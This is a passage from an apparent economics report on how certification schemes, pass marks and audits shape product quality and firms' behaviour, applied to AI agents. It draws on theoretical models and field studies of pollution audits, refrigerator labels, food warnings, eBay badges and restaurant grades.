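In one model of certification, a product is either high or low quality, and only the seller knows which. When sellers pay for certification, only those with high-quality products buy it, so buyers know what they are getting. When buyers pay, some low-quality sellers charge the high-quality price and hope to escape inspection. Buyers inspect only some of the time, so they sometimes buy without knowing the product's quality.

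A certifier paid by buyers earns more when they are less sure of quality. Suppose a shop is offered an agent for $90,000 that is worth $100,000 if careful and $40,000 if careless. If the shop is 99% sure that the agent is careful, an inspection is worth only $500 to it, a 1% chance of avoiding a $50,000 loss. If the shop is five-sixths sure, it would break even on average by buying without an inspection, and would pay up to about $8,300 for one. Stahl and Strausz find that a certifier in this position sets its price to keep the market as opaque as possible. The certifier would earn more by charging sellers, so Stahl and Strausz see no need for a regulator to decide who pays. They make an exception for subsidised certification priced below its cost, where charging buyers may be better for society.

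This only partly defends charging sellers, because Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier is honest. They justify the assumption by arguing that a low-quality seller would want to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the fee. But a developer that pays the fee may also get to choose the certifier and decide whether to rehire it. Their model leaves out both possibilities because it has only one certifier and one round of trade.

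### Why a certifier might skimp on testing

A certifier can help buyers by getting sellers to reveal what they already know, or by finding out something that nobody knows. In *Informative Certification*, a manuscript for the Review of Economic Studies, Celik and Strausz (2026) call the seller's private knowledge soft information and new test results hard information. They find that a monopoly certifier draws out all the soft information but limits its testing, even when testing is free.

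In the running example, a product is either high or low quality, and the seller knows only the probability, θ, that it is high quality. θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across sellers. Buyers want two units of a high-quality product but only one of a low-quality product, so better information helps them order the right amount. When buyer and seller agree on θ, the sale is worth θ² more than the purchase of an ordinary low-quality product.

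If a certifier sells everyone the same empty certificate, as Lizzeri's does, buyers put the probability at 0.5. A sale is then worth 0.25, so the certifier can charge 0.25. It can earn more with a public menu that offers the same empty certificate at any price from 0 to 1. A buyer who sees a seller pay 0.64 concludes that θ is 0.8, which makes the sale worth exactly 0.64. Every seller breaks even whatever it pays, so none has a reason to misrepresent itself, and the certifier earns 1/3 on average. Full testing would raise the average value of a sale to 1/2, but sellers with almost no chance of passing would pay almost nothing for the test, so the certifier would have to offer it for free for everyone to take it.

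The most profitable menu in this example includes no testing. A test is worth more to sellers who expect to do well. If the certifier offers weak sellers an informative test at a price they will accept, strong sellers will want the same deal, and the certifier must let them keep more money to stop them taking it. The incentive to test grows with the value of information. If a sale were worth θ⁴ instead of θ², sellers with θ above two thirds would get a full test and the others a partial one.

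Celik and Strausz suggest that regulators pay too much attention to certifiers' fees and conflicts of interest, and could instead set minimum standards for tests and investigations. They warn that tougher tests might discourage weaker sellers from applying. Their policy conclusion rests on the delicate assumptions that buyers see which option each seller chose and draw the right inference from it, and that the certifier can't charge according to the result. If it could, it would test fully and charge only for good results, but regulators often prohibit such fees because they invite manipulation.

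### How well the assumptions fit AI

Lizzeri's model of a monopoly certifier fits a private scheme like AIUC-1, in which one company issues the certificate and accredits the auditors, better than it fits ISO/IEC 42001, where a developer can choose among certification bodies. But the certifier in his model has power because buyers treat an uncertified product as the worst on the market. As long as many good agents have no certificate, a shop has little reason to assume the worst of an uncertified one, and a certifier can't charge much for a certificate that reveals nothing. It would be more able to do so if big customers or insurers began to insist on its certificate.

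Audits of AI systems can be expensive, especially those that last months, and high costs favour coarse grades. But in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the cost matters relative to what the developer stands to gain. A $40,000 audit of an agent with one customer gives a *c* of 0.4 if the best agents are worth $100,000. With 100 such customers, *c* is 0.004, and every developer whose agent is worth more than $800 a year per customer would apply even under exact grades. The need to attract applicants is therefore a good reason for certifiers to publish less detail about start-ups and custom-built systems, but a poor reason to do so for large developers, unless those developers have other reasons to fear publication, such as trade secrets or lawsuits.

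Lizzeri assumes that sellers know their own quality, as do Harbaugh and Rasmusen. Brightdesk didn't know that 12 of 400 refund attacks would succeed until the testers tried them, so its position is closer to the models of DeMarzo and colleagues and of Asseyer and Weksler, in which sellers start out not knowing their quality. Celik and Strausz assume that sellers have partial knowledge, which may be closer still, since a developer knows how much care it took but not how its agent will respond to attacks that nobody has tried. But their menu would work only if shops could see which option each developer had bought.

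A developer can also commission a test and withhold a result it dislikes, as DeMarzo and colleagues describe. One remedy would be to publish the names of applicants that fail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen leave failures out of their model because the sellers in it know in advance whether they will pass, but the two note that revealing failed attempts can matter when firms are unsure of their own quality.

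Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot without the developer's permission, so testers don't have to blur their findings to get developers to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen observe that camera makers likewise can't stop reviewers from rating their products, and that review sites, which don't have to attract applicants, tend to publish detailed scores. The participation argument does apply when testers need something only the developer can supply, such as records of internal testing or access to unreleased models.

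The assumption that quality is fixed fits AI worst. Brightdesk changed its agent as soon as it saw the first results, but made only the changes required to pass.

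## Models of how a threshold redirects safety work

When developers can improve their products, a credential affects both how safe those products are and what buyers know about them. A developer might meet a new criterion by taking engineers off another safety problem, or it might hire more engineers because certified products sell for more. Economic models of effort help predict which will happen.

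### Checkable and uncheckable work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the exam.

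In the model, the answer depends on how much unmeasured work the measured work displaces. Call the value of one more unit of measured work *B*₁ and the value of one more unit of unmeasured work *B*₂, and suppose that each extra unit of measured work displaces *d* units of unmeasured work. If measurement is free of error, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

If the two kinds of work compete for the same hours, *d* is positive, so the reward should be less than *B*₁ and may be zero. If doing one makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the reward should be more than *B*₁. The developer of a refund agent faces both situations. Keeping a log of everything the agent does would satisfy an auditor and also help engineers find faults that no auditor asked about. But writing a policy document for the auditor takes time away from testing.

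Suppose a developer has 10 units of safety effort and splits them evenly between checkable work, which a certifier can verify, and uncheckable work. Safety is the product of the two, so neither kind of work is any use without the other. It starts at 5 × 5 = 25, and one more unit of either kind would add 5. If the budget is fixed, *d* is 1 and the formula sets the reward for checkable work at zero.

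Now suppose that shops insist on a credential that requires 8 checkable units. With a fixed budget, the developer moves to 8 checkable and 2 uncheckable units, and safety falls from 25 to 16, a loss of over a third. But if certified products earn enough to pay for 14 units, the developer can do 8 and 6, and safety rises to 48. Keeping safety at 25 takes a much smaller budget increase. With 8 checkable units, the developer needs about 3.1 uncheckable units, which requires a budget increase of just over 11%, compared with 40% for the 14 units.

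The harm from diverted effort also depends on how far the credential moves the developer from a good split. With the budget fixed at 10, a requirement of 6 checkable units would lower safety only from 25 to 24, while a requirement of 9 would lower it to 9. If the developer had been putting only 2 units into checkable work and 8 into the rest, a requirement of 5 would raise safety from 16 to 25 without any increase in total effort.

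The optimistic case doesn't explain why the developer would spend 6 units on work that no certifier rewards. Each uncheckable unit now adds 8 to safety instead of 5, but that matters only to a developer that gains from safety itself, perhaps because it pays for accidents or loses customers after them. A developer that cared only about the badge would do its 8 checkable units and keep the rest of the money. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the right reward depends on how the two tasks interact in the worker's costs, not on how they interact in the employer's benefits.

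Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case. A homeowner can tell whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's care, without which the job is worthless. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide them between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's time away from care, so the best contract pays no bonus.

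If shops paid a little more for every checkable unit, a developer as indifferent as this builder would do 10 checkable units and no uncheckable ones, and safety would fall to zero. A pass mark of 8 would do less damage because the ninth and tenth checkable units would earn nothing. So when a certifier can observe only checkable work, a coarse badge may be safer than a detailed score of the same work. The argument is weaker if developers have their own reasons to care about safety, and it no longer holds if the detailed score covers the work that the badge misses.

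Another remedy is to divide the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first doesn't distract the second. A developer could keep a separate team for risks the certifier doesn't test. A buyer who saw only the credential couldn't tell whether that team existed, or whether the developer had cut its budget to pay for the audit.

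### Giving up, pushing and stopping

A credential rewards effort only if that effort lifts the product over the pass mark, so its effect depends on how far from the mark a developer starts. Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, models a certifier that measures quality exactly and wants to raise average quality, but can do so only through what it tells the market. More able developers can reach any given quality at lower cost.

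Suppose a developer with ability *θ* must spend *q*²/(2*θ*) to make an agent worth *q* to a shop, with both amounts in thousands of dollars a year. If the certifier publishes exact values, the developer's profit is *q* − *q*²/(2*θ*), which is highest when *q* equals *θ*. A developer with ability 40 makes an agent worth $40,000 a year, and one with ability 90 makes an agent worth $90,000 a year.

If the certifier switches to a pass mark of $60,000, a developer with ability 20 would have to spend $90,000 to make an agent that sells for $60,000, so it gives up. A developer with ability 40 can reach the mark for $45,000, so it improves its agent from $40,000 to $60,000. A developer with ability 90 cuts its agent's quality from $90,000 to $60,000, because a better agent would sell for the same price. Developers with ability below 30 give up, and all the others bunch exactly at the mark. Researchers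 look for this bunching in field data.

This badge gives buyers complete information, because every certified agent is worth exactly $60,000. The pass mark has removed the differences between certified products, which badges in models with fixed quality hide.

Whether this raises average quality depends on how many developers are close enough to the pass mark to improve and meet it. Xiao proves that pass-or-fail is the best fixed rule when abilities are concentrated towards the top. When most developers have middling abilities, the best rule is a minimum standard with exact scores above it. When abilities are concentrated towards the bottom and the least able developers can achieve almost nothing, exact scores for everyone are best. The table applies the cost formula above to four markets, each with abilities from 0 to 100, using the best pass mark for each.

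| How abilities are spread | Average quality, exact scores ($ thousand) | Average quality, best pass-or-fail | Average quality, best minimum with exact scores above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low | 33 | 30 | 33 |
| Even | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mostly middling | 50 | 54 | 55 |
| Mostly high | 67 | 77 | 77 |

Pass-or-fail does well in the last row only because the pass mark is very demanding. The best mark in that market is about $115,000, which even the ablest developer would not reach if the certifier published exact scores. A mark of $60,000 would give an average of $55,000, compared with $67,000 from exact scores. DeMarzo and colleagues expect sellers to choose tests that are too easy, so credentials whose pass marks suit sellers may lose the advantage of a demanding mark.

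If a certifier can't set a high pass mark, it can publish exact scores above the mark, which at least stops able developers from doing only enough to pass. In the market with evenly spread abilities, a pass mark of $60,000 alone gives an average quality of $42,000, and adding exact scores above it raises the average to $50,000. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's honors scheme has the same structure, although they chose it to attract applicants.

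Xiao finds that if abilities in a market cluster around two levels, the best fixed rule can be a scale of high pass, low pass and fail rather than a single pass mark. An AI market with a few large laboratories and many start-ups might fit this pattern, in which case a single mark would be too easy for the laboratories or out of reach for the start-ups.

Xiao's certifier is unusually well informed, because it observes the one quality that buyers care about. Developers can also control that quality precisely, so none of them needs a safety margin. Xiao judges schemes by average quality, which may be the wrong goal for a safety regulator. In the model, developers who give up make worthless agents that nobody buys, but in a real market some shops would buy them. A high pass mark is easier to defend if the law keeps uncertified products off the market.

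Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, model a market with a single profit-maximising certifier, where sellers choose the quality of their goods. If every seller received the same certificate and it revealed nothing, as in Lizzeri's earlier model, sellers would have no reason to make anything good, so the certifier has to reveal some information. Quality and efficiency are higher than they would be without the certifier, but quality stays below the level that fully informed buyers would bring about.

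Sellers provide less quality because they don't capture the full benefit of an improvement, according to McClure's (2015) slides on *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*. Xiao describes one profit-maximising scheme for a certifier that charges a flat fee. The certifier reveals a product's quality with some probability and otherwise issues a nearly uninformative certificate. If it revealed quality 60% of the time, a developer would earn only 60 cents for each extra dollar of quality, and average quality in the market with evenly spread abilities would fall from $50,000 to $30,000.

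A few extra tiers can recover much of what a single pass mark loses, at least in how buyers choose among sellers. *Optimal Simple Ratings* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2026) finds that for many common distributions of quality, two well-chosen tiers capture at least half of the benefit of full disclosure, and five typically capture over 90%. The method sets the tiers from the existing distribution of quality, so these figures are a better guide to how well ratings sort products than to how well they motivate developers.

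### When the score itself becomes less accurate

Developers can also raise a score without doing any useful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game a judgement. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about how they would otherwise behave.

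A follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), examines how a decision-maker should respond to gaming. Suppose an audit score equals a developer's real safety plus whatever the developer adds by gaming, and that developers game more when buyers pay more per point. Suppose also that developers vary as much in their skill at gaming as in their safety, and that the two are unrelated.

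If buyers ignored the scores, nobody would game them and they would be accurate. If buyers took every point at face value, gaming would account for half the variation in scores, and buyers' average squared error would be as large as if they had ignored the scores. Buyers who realise this will discount the scores, which reduces gaming and makes the scores more accurate. This settles when buyers count each point as about 0.68 of a point, which leaves 32% of the error they would make by ignoring the scores. They could reduce that to 29% by committing to count each point as only 0.59.

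Frankel and Kartik prove that the best commitment always puts less weight on the score than buyers would otherwise settle on. But buyers would find such a commitment hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, there is so little gaming that each point is worth about 0.74, so any single buyer would do better by trusting the score more. Frankel and Kartik suggest this gives a government a reason to intervene in competitive markets. A regulator that used audit scores in its own decisions could also commit to a rule in advance.

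These results cover rules under which every point counts equally, whereas a pass mark ties the whole reward to reaching one score. Brightdesk's certifier allows 4 successful refund attacks in 400, so a developer whose agent gives in to 5 could gain the full value of the badge by gaming the test slightly. A developer whose agent gives in to 2 or 40 would gain nothing by doing the same.

Wider use of a score can make it less informative for the people who already rely on it. In the model in *Muddled Information*, showing people's actions to more observers can reduce what existing observers learn, because the people being observed have more at stake. If insurers began to set premiums by an audit score that shops already used, shops might learn less about safety from it.

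Making a test harder to game can also increase gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that a partial improvement has this effect when scores set prices and gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores. Suppose a unit of gaming adds 3 points to a score, and shops trust the score so little that they pay only $100 a point. The unit earns $300. If the certifier improves its test so that a unit of gaming adds only 2 points, and shops, trusting the score more, pay $200 a point, the unit earns $400. This problem doesn't arise when scores decide who gets a fixed number of places, such as three supplier slots on a government contract.

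Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming produces nothing of value, which may be too pessimistic. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2023), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested this assumption on Brazil's national school exam, the ENEM. Federal universities began using it for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017, so similar students took the same exam with high or low stakes depending on where they lived and when they took it. When the stakes were higher, students' scores correlated roughly 10% to 30% more strongly with whether they stayed in college and graduated. Preparation seems to have improved a wide range of skills useful in college.

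Higher stakes also widened the gap in average scores between private and public school students by about 10%. AI credentials raise a similar concern, because a well-funded developer could buy more preparation than a small rival. The encouraging parallel, that preparation can lead to real learning, depends on the breadth of the test. The ENEM has 180 questions in four subjects and an essay, so students could not easily prepare for it without learning something. An audit with a few known attack types would leave more room for narrow preparation, and only tests of AI models themselves can show how much occurs.

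### Two models of AI markets

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a large language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider invests in safety and negotiates its fees, then the firms add their own safety work. Accidents cost the firms money, so they have a reason to invest even without a regulator. Competition generally makes them invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because its work benefits every firm but it can't collect the full value in fees.

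In this model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment. Suppose a firm would otherwise choose the equivalent of 1,000 examples of safety training data. A minimum of 800 changes nothing, and a minimum of 1,500 raises the total to 1,500, unless the cost makes the firm stop using the AI model. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak standard could lower safety.

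A standard that applies only to the provider can make the audited model safer without making the product that customers use any safer. If a firm wants safety work worth 1,000 examples in total and the provider's work is worth 600, the firm adds 400. If an audit then forces the provider up to 900, the firm adds only 100 and the total stays at 1,000. The product becomes safer only when the standard requires more from the provider than the total the firm would have chosen anyway.

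Tsoy's reassuring result about minimum standards depends heavily on what the regulator can observe. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which for the firms' products targets the probability of an accident, the outcome people care about. The main model has a single measure of safety, and improving it doesn't make the product less useful. Tsoy expects a version with several safety properties to behave similarly, but perfect enforcement would still leave developers no uncheckable work to neglect. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

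In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider a certificate that brings access instead of a higher price. They ask who should decide whether an AI agent may operate a person's account on a platform, for example to shop or make bookings. Under their proposal, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it could still refuse an uncertified one. If the standard is stricter than the agent's provider would have chosen, and access is worth the cost, the provider invests exactly enough to pass. Providers with high compliance costs don't apply.

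Zhang and Xu then assume that the certifier measures risk with some error. If the certifier demands high confidence that an agent meets the limit, the effective standard becomes stricter than the published one. Extra investment also raises the chance of passing, so a provider may have a reason to go beyond the minimum.

Brightdesk is in this position with data leaks, where its agent only just passed. If the agent's true leak rate is 1%, it has only about a 65% chance of passing another 300-attempt test. Halving the rate would raise that chance to 93%, and halving it again would raise it to 99%. Because test results are noisy, Brightdesk has a strong reason to halve the rate once but much less reason to do it again. The badge gives it no reason to reduce the agent's false statements, which have no numerical limit.

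Noise also lets some unsafe agents pass and causes some safe ones to fail, so Zhang and Xu recommend monitoring, liability and suspension after certification, and appeals for agents that fail. They warn that needlessly costly or opaque standards could keep competitors out.

In Zhang and Xu's model, a single investment makes an agent both more capable and more compliant, though they acknowledge that a richer model would separate the two. Neither their model nor Tsoy's can represent a provider that improves its compliance by neglecting something else, so neither contradicts Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about diverted effort.

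## Field studies of firms facing a threshold

Xiao's model predicts that firms will bunch exactly at a pass mark, and in real markets they often seem to. Economists have found clusters just on the passing side of limits on factory pollution, refrigerators' electricity use and the sugar in breakfast cereal. A cluster can form because firms changed their products or because someone recorded false numbers, and the reported figures look the same either way. Someone with no stake in the result has to measure again to tell which happened, as researchers did at several hundred factories in western India.

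### False readings in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who must visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

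*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a reformed system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose its own. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the results. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched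 these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The legal limits on pollution were the same for both groups of plants.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for particulates, the fine matter in smoke.

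| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. The back-checks would have clustered at the limit too if plants had been aiming for it, or if the regulator had set it where most plants already were. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, so the false reports hid some of the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to sample and document a very low reading.

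Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the usual system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, and most of them still exceeded the legal limits.

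They had a reason to cut anyway, because the regulator looked at how far over the limit a plant was. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 50% over, it responded with a closure notice or a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was over ten times the limit. A plant at twelve times the limit could therefore gain a lot by cutting to four times the limit. If the regulator had received only a pass or a fail, that plant would have had no reason to make such a partial cut and might not have cut at all.

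The size of the fall in pollution is uncertain. A few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings, and capping extreme values reduces the estimate from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues believe the high readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also bad. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. If the experiment had run longer than two years, the colleges doing the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

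Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where anyone other than the audited party hires the auditor. Their experiment is the best evidence that, when there is a pass mark, auditors can write worthless reports under one set of incentives and much better ones under another.

### Products built to the mark

American refrigerators also bunch at efficiency thresholds, but in their case manufacturers seem to change the product's design. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde 2022) compared the efficiency of full-size models on the US market from 2003 to 2010 with the federal minimum standard, which every refrigerator must meet, and the threshold for the ENERGY STAR mark. To earn the mark, a model had to use at least 10% less electricity than the minimum standard allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency raised this requirement to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. For a refrigerator that could legally use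 500 kilowatt-hours a year, the limit for earning the mark fell from 450 kilowatt-hours to 425 and then to 400.

Most refrigerator models sat at one of the two thresholds. Few fell between them or exceeded the ENERGY STAR threshold. Each time the agency announced a stricter threshold, usually a year before it took effect, manufacturers brought out qualifying models within the same year. Once the new threshold took effect, they dropped the models that had lost the label. Individual manufacturers sold models at both thresholds, so the two clusters did not come from separate groups of efficient and inefficient firms.

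This fits the prediction that firms able to exceed the mark will stop at it. Manufacturers that could meet a tougher standard within a year could probably have beaten the old one, but few did until the agency announced a change. Houde mentions that manufacturers may also hold back improvements so that the regulator sets an easier mark next time. If AI developers did the same, a certifier that based its next pass mark on current products would set it too low.

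The bunching happened even though a separate mandatory label, EnergyGuide, gives each model's estimated running cost. Houde's earlier work found that some buyers used that estimate, some looked only for the star, and many ignored energy altogether. Those who looked for the star would pay more for it than the electricity it saved was worth, and certified refrigerators sold for 1% to 6% more than similar models without it. Publishing the running cost therefore did not stop manufacturers from designing models to just meet the star's threshold, because enough customers still relied on the star. Houde warns in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a coarse certificate can crowd out high quality in this way.

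Houde has no comparable market without ENERGY STAR, so the study can't show how efficient refrigerators would have been without the label. The share of models that only just met the legal minimum shrank over time, possibly in part because of the label. The consumption figures also came from the manufacturers. Until 2010 a company could get the label by sending the agency a list of qualifying models, and the agency moved towards independent testing after congressional investigators found the programme too lenient. Some of the bunching may therefore reflect generous measurement, although the rapid turnover of models suggests much of it was real.

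Chile's food labels offer clearer evidence of improvement. Since June 2016, a packaged food with too much sugar, salt, saturated fat or energy has had to carry a warning on the front. The law's first limits for sugar and energy were 22.5 grams and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied 94 breakfast cereals, using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers and nutrition tables from before and after the law.

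| Breakfast cereals in Chile | Calories | Sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit in 2016 | 55 | 27 |
| Of those, under the limit by 2018 | 13 | 9 |
| Of those, only just under | 8 | 6 |
| Change in the average across all cereals, weighted by sales before the law | −2.8% | −11.5% |

Two thirds of the cereals that started above the sugar limit, and three quarters of those that started above the calorie limit, stayed over it and carried the warning. Most of the cereals that got under a limit stopped close to it. The average bowl still contained noticeably less sugar, because the cereals that got under the sugar limit had to cut a lot to do so.

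Manufacturers had good reason to avoid the label, because sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones. The drop was about 40% for cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories, and it lasted. Sales of cereals that people already knew were fattening dipped but recovered within six months, since shoppers learned little from the label.

Barahona and colleagues then built a model of the cereal market to separate the labels' effects on shoppers from their effects on manufacturers. If recipes and prices had stayed fixed, the labels would have benefited shoppers by 1.1% of what they spent on cereal. Allowing manufacturers to change both raised the benefit to 1.8%. The best limit also depends on whether recipes can change. With fixed recipes, it is the one that tells shoppers most about the cereals already on the shelf, but a stricter limit is better if manufacturers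 can respond, because it pushes them to change their recipes more. In the model, the stricter limit cut sugar intake by a further 38% and raised the gain to shoppers by 20%.

The nutrition figures behind these estimates come from manufacturers' own tables on the packets, and the comparison of recipes before and after the law has no control group of unregulated cereals. The welfare figures assume that manufacturers replaced sugar and calories with ingredients that left the taste unchanged. The warnings don't cover these substitutes, so they wouldn't alert consumers to any health risks the substitutes had. For foods in general, Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, in *Food Labeling Policies*, found that consumers' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. Bunching varied widely between types of food, which they think reflects the cost of reformulating each type.

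### Raising the bar on eBay

In September 2009, the online marketplace eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with one that was harder to earn, "eBay Top Rated Seller". The new badge also required that low ratings and buyers' complaints stay below about 0.5% of a seller's transactions. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. Although the rules were the same across the site's 400 product categories, some categories lost half of their badges and others less than a tenth. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, compared the categories that lost many badges with those that lost few.

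The median seller had 100% positive feedback, so the researchers needed a better measure of quality than the one buyers saw. They divided each seller's number of positive ratings by its total number of transactions, including those that buyers never rated.

Hui and colleagues expected a badge that was harder to earn to attract the best and the worst new sellers and deter those in the middle. The best sellers would gain because the badge would now set them apart from merely good ones. Middling sellers would lose a badge they could once have earned. The worst would gain because the unbadged group would now include those middling sellers, so buyers would think better of everyone in it. In terms of the earlier models, a seller's silence is weaker evidence of low quality when fewer sellers can earn the badge.

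The data broadly support this. In the categories that lost more badges, the best newcomers were better than before and the worst appeared to be worse, though only the change at the top was statistically significant. The average quality of newcomers rose slightly and stayed higher for at least a year. The number of newcomers also rose, but this effect faded after about six months. By a rough calculation, buyers were about 2% better off. Most of the newcomers were established eBay sellers moving into another category, so the results are weaker evidence about entirely new sellers.

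Existing sellers as a whole did not improve measurably. In the first six months, only those who had lost the badge did, and the improvement came from the ones who regained it within three months. They were close enough to the new threshold for the effort to be worthwhile. Between the seventh and twelfth months, sellers who had kept their badge also improved more in the most affected categories. The new badge brought lower fees and a higher place in search results, so sellers had reasons to want it beyond buyers' trust.

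Whether a wider spread of quality is good depends on what people are buying. In an interview for the American Economic Association's summary *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui suggested that a ride-hailing service might do better to lower its bar. Passengers don't need a superb driver, and the service mainly wants to keep out terrible ones. Many safety problems are similar. A shop gains a little if its best refund agent improves, but a single reckless agent with access to payments can cost it a lot. A demanding AI credential could make the bottom of the market worse, because respectable developers who miss the bar would also be uncertified, making careless ones harder to spot.

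### Whether more grades help

The natural remedy for firms bunching at one pass mark is to set several marks. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. A television report had shown hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens two months earlier, and the county's board had voted for the scheme the following month. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

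Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspections with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The county's restaurants took in $7.9 billion a year, so the better grade was worth about $20,000 a year in revenue to an average restaurant. They also estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.

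Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning, which neither restaurants nor inspectors could manipulate. They estimated that the grade cards had cut admissions by 20%. This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades.

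Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned this result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, which extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, and that admissions then fell across southern California as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same "effect" there.

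In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was large only relative to the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of the south. The southern comparison is more convincing because the outbreak was in the south.

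The grades may still have prevented illness. In a working paper on the same data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explained that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so better study designs could miss even a substantial benefit. They also didn't challenge the findings on scores and revenue. There is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades and that scores went up, but no reliable evidence on whether fewer people fell ill.

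The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors became more lenient over time. *Fudging the nudge* reports grade inflation in San Diego and finds that inspectors' scores in New York varied too much for the grades to be reliable. Adding grades puts more firms within reach of a boundary, so more of them have an incentive to improve and a temptation to cheat.

Firms may not need a lenient inspector to get a better rating if they supply some of the numbers themselves. The US government's star ratings for nursing homes combine inspectors' findings with information that the homes report about their own staffing and residents. A home can therefore gain a star by hiring nurses or by describing its residents' health more favourably, and a family comparing four stars with three can't tell which it did. Checking the reported figures, as in Gujarat, would help with this,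 but having five levels instead of two does not. The evidence that families act on nursing-home report cards is also weak. Ho and colleagues cite 2012 research by Werner and others, which found that patients chose higher-rated homes but that the effect was minimal.

Even an exact and truthful score can mislead if firms choose what goes into it. New York State publishes death rates for heart bypass surgery. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 routine patients, each with a 1% risk of dying, and 20 very sick patients, each with a 10% risk. Its expected death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away ten of the very sick patients, the expected rate falls to 2%, even though its surgeons are no better.

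New York adjusts its figures for how ill patients are, which removes much of the reward for turning people away. But doctors can still avoid patients who show signs of risk that aren't in the records. According to Ho and colleagues, Dranove and colleagues concluded in a 2003 study of cardiac surgery report cards that this kind of selection by hospitals left society worse off.

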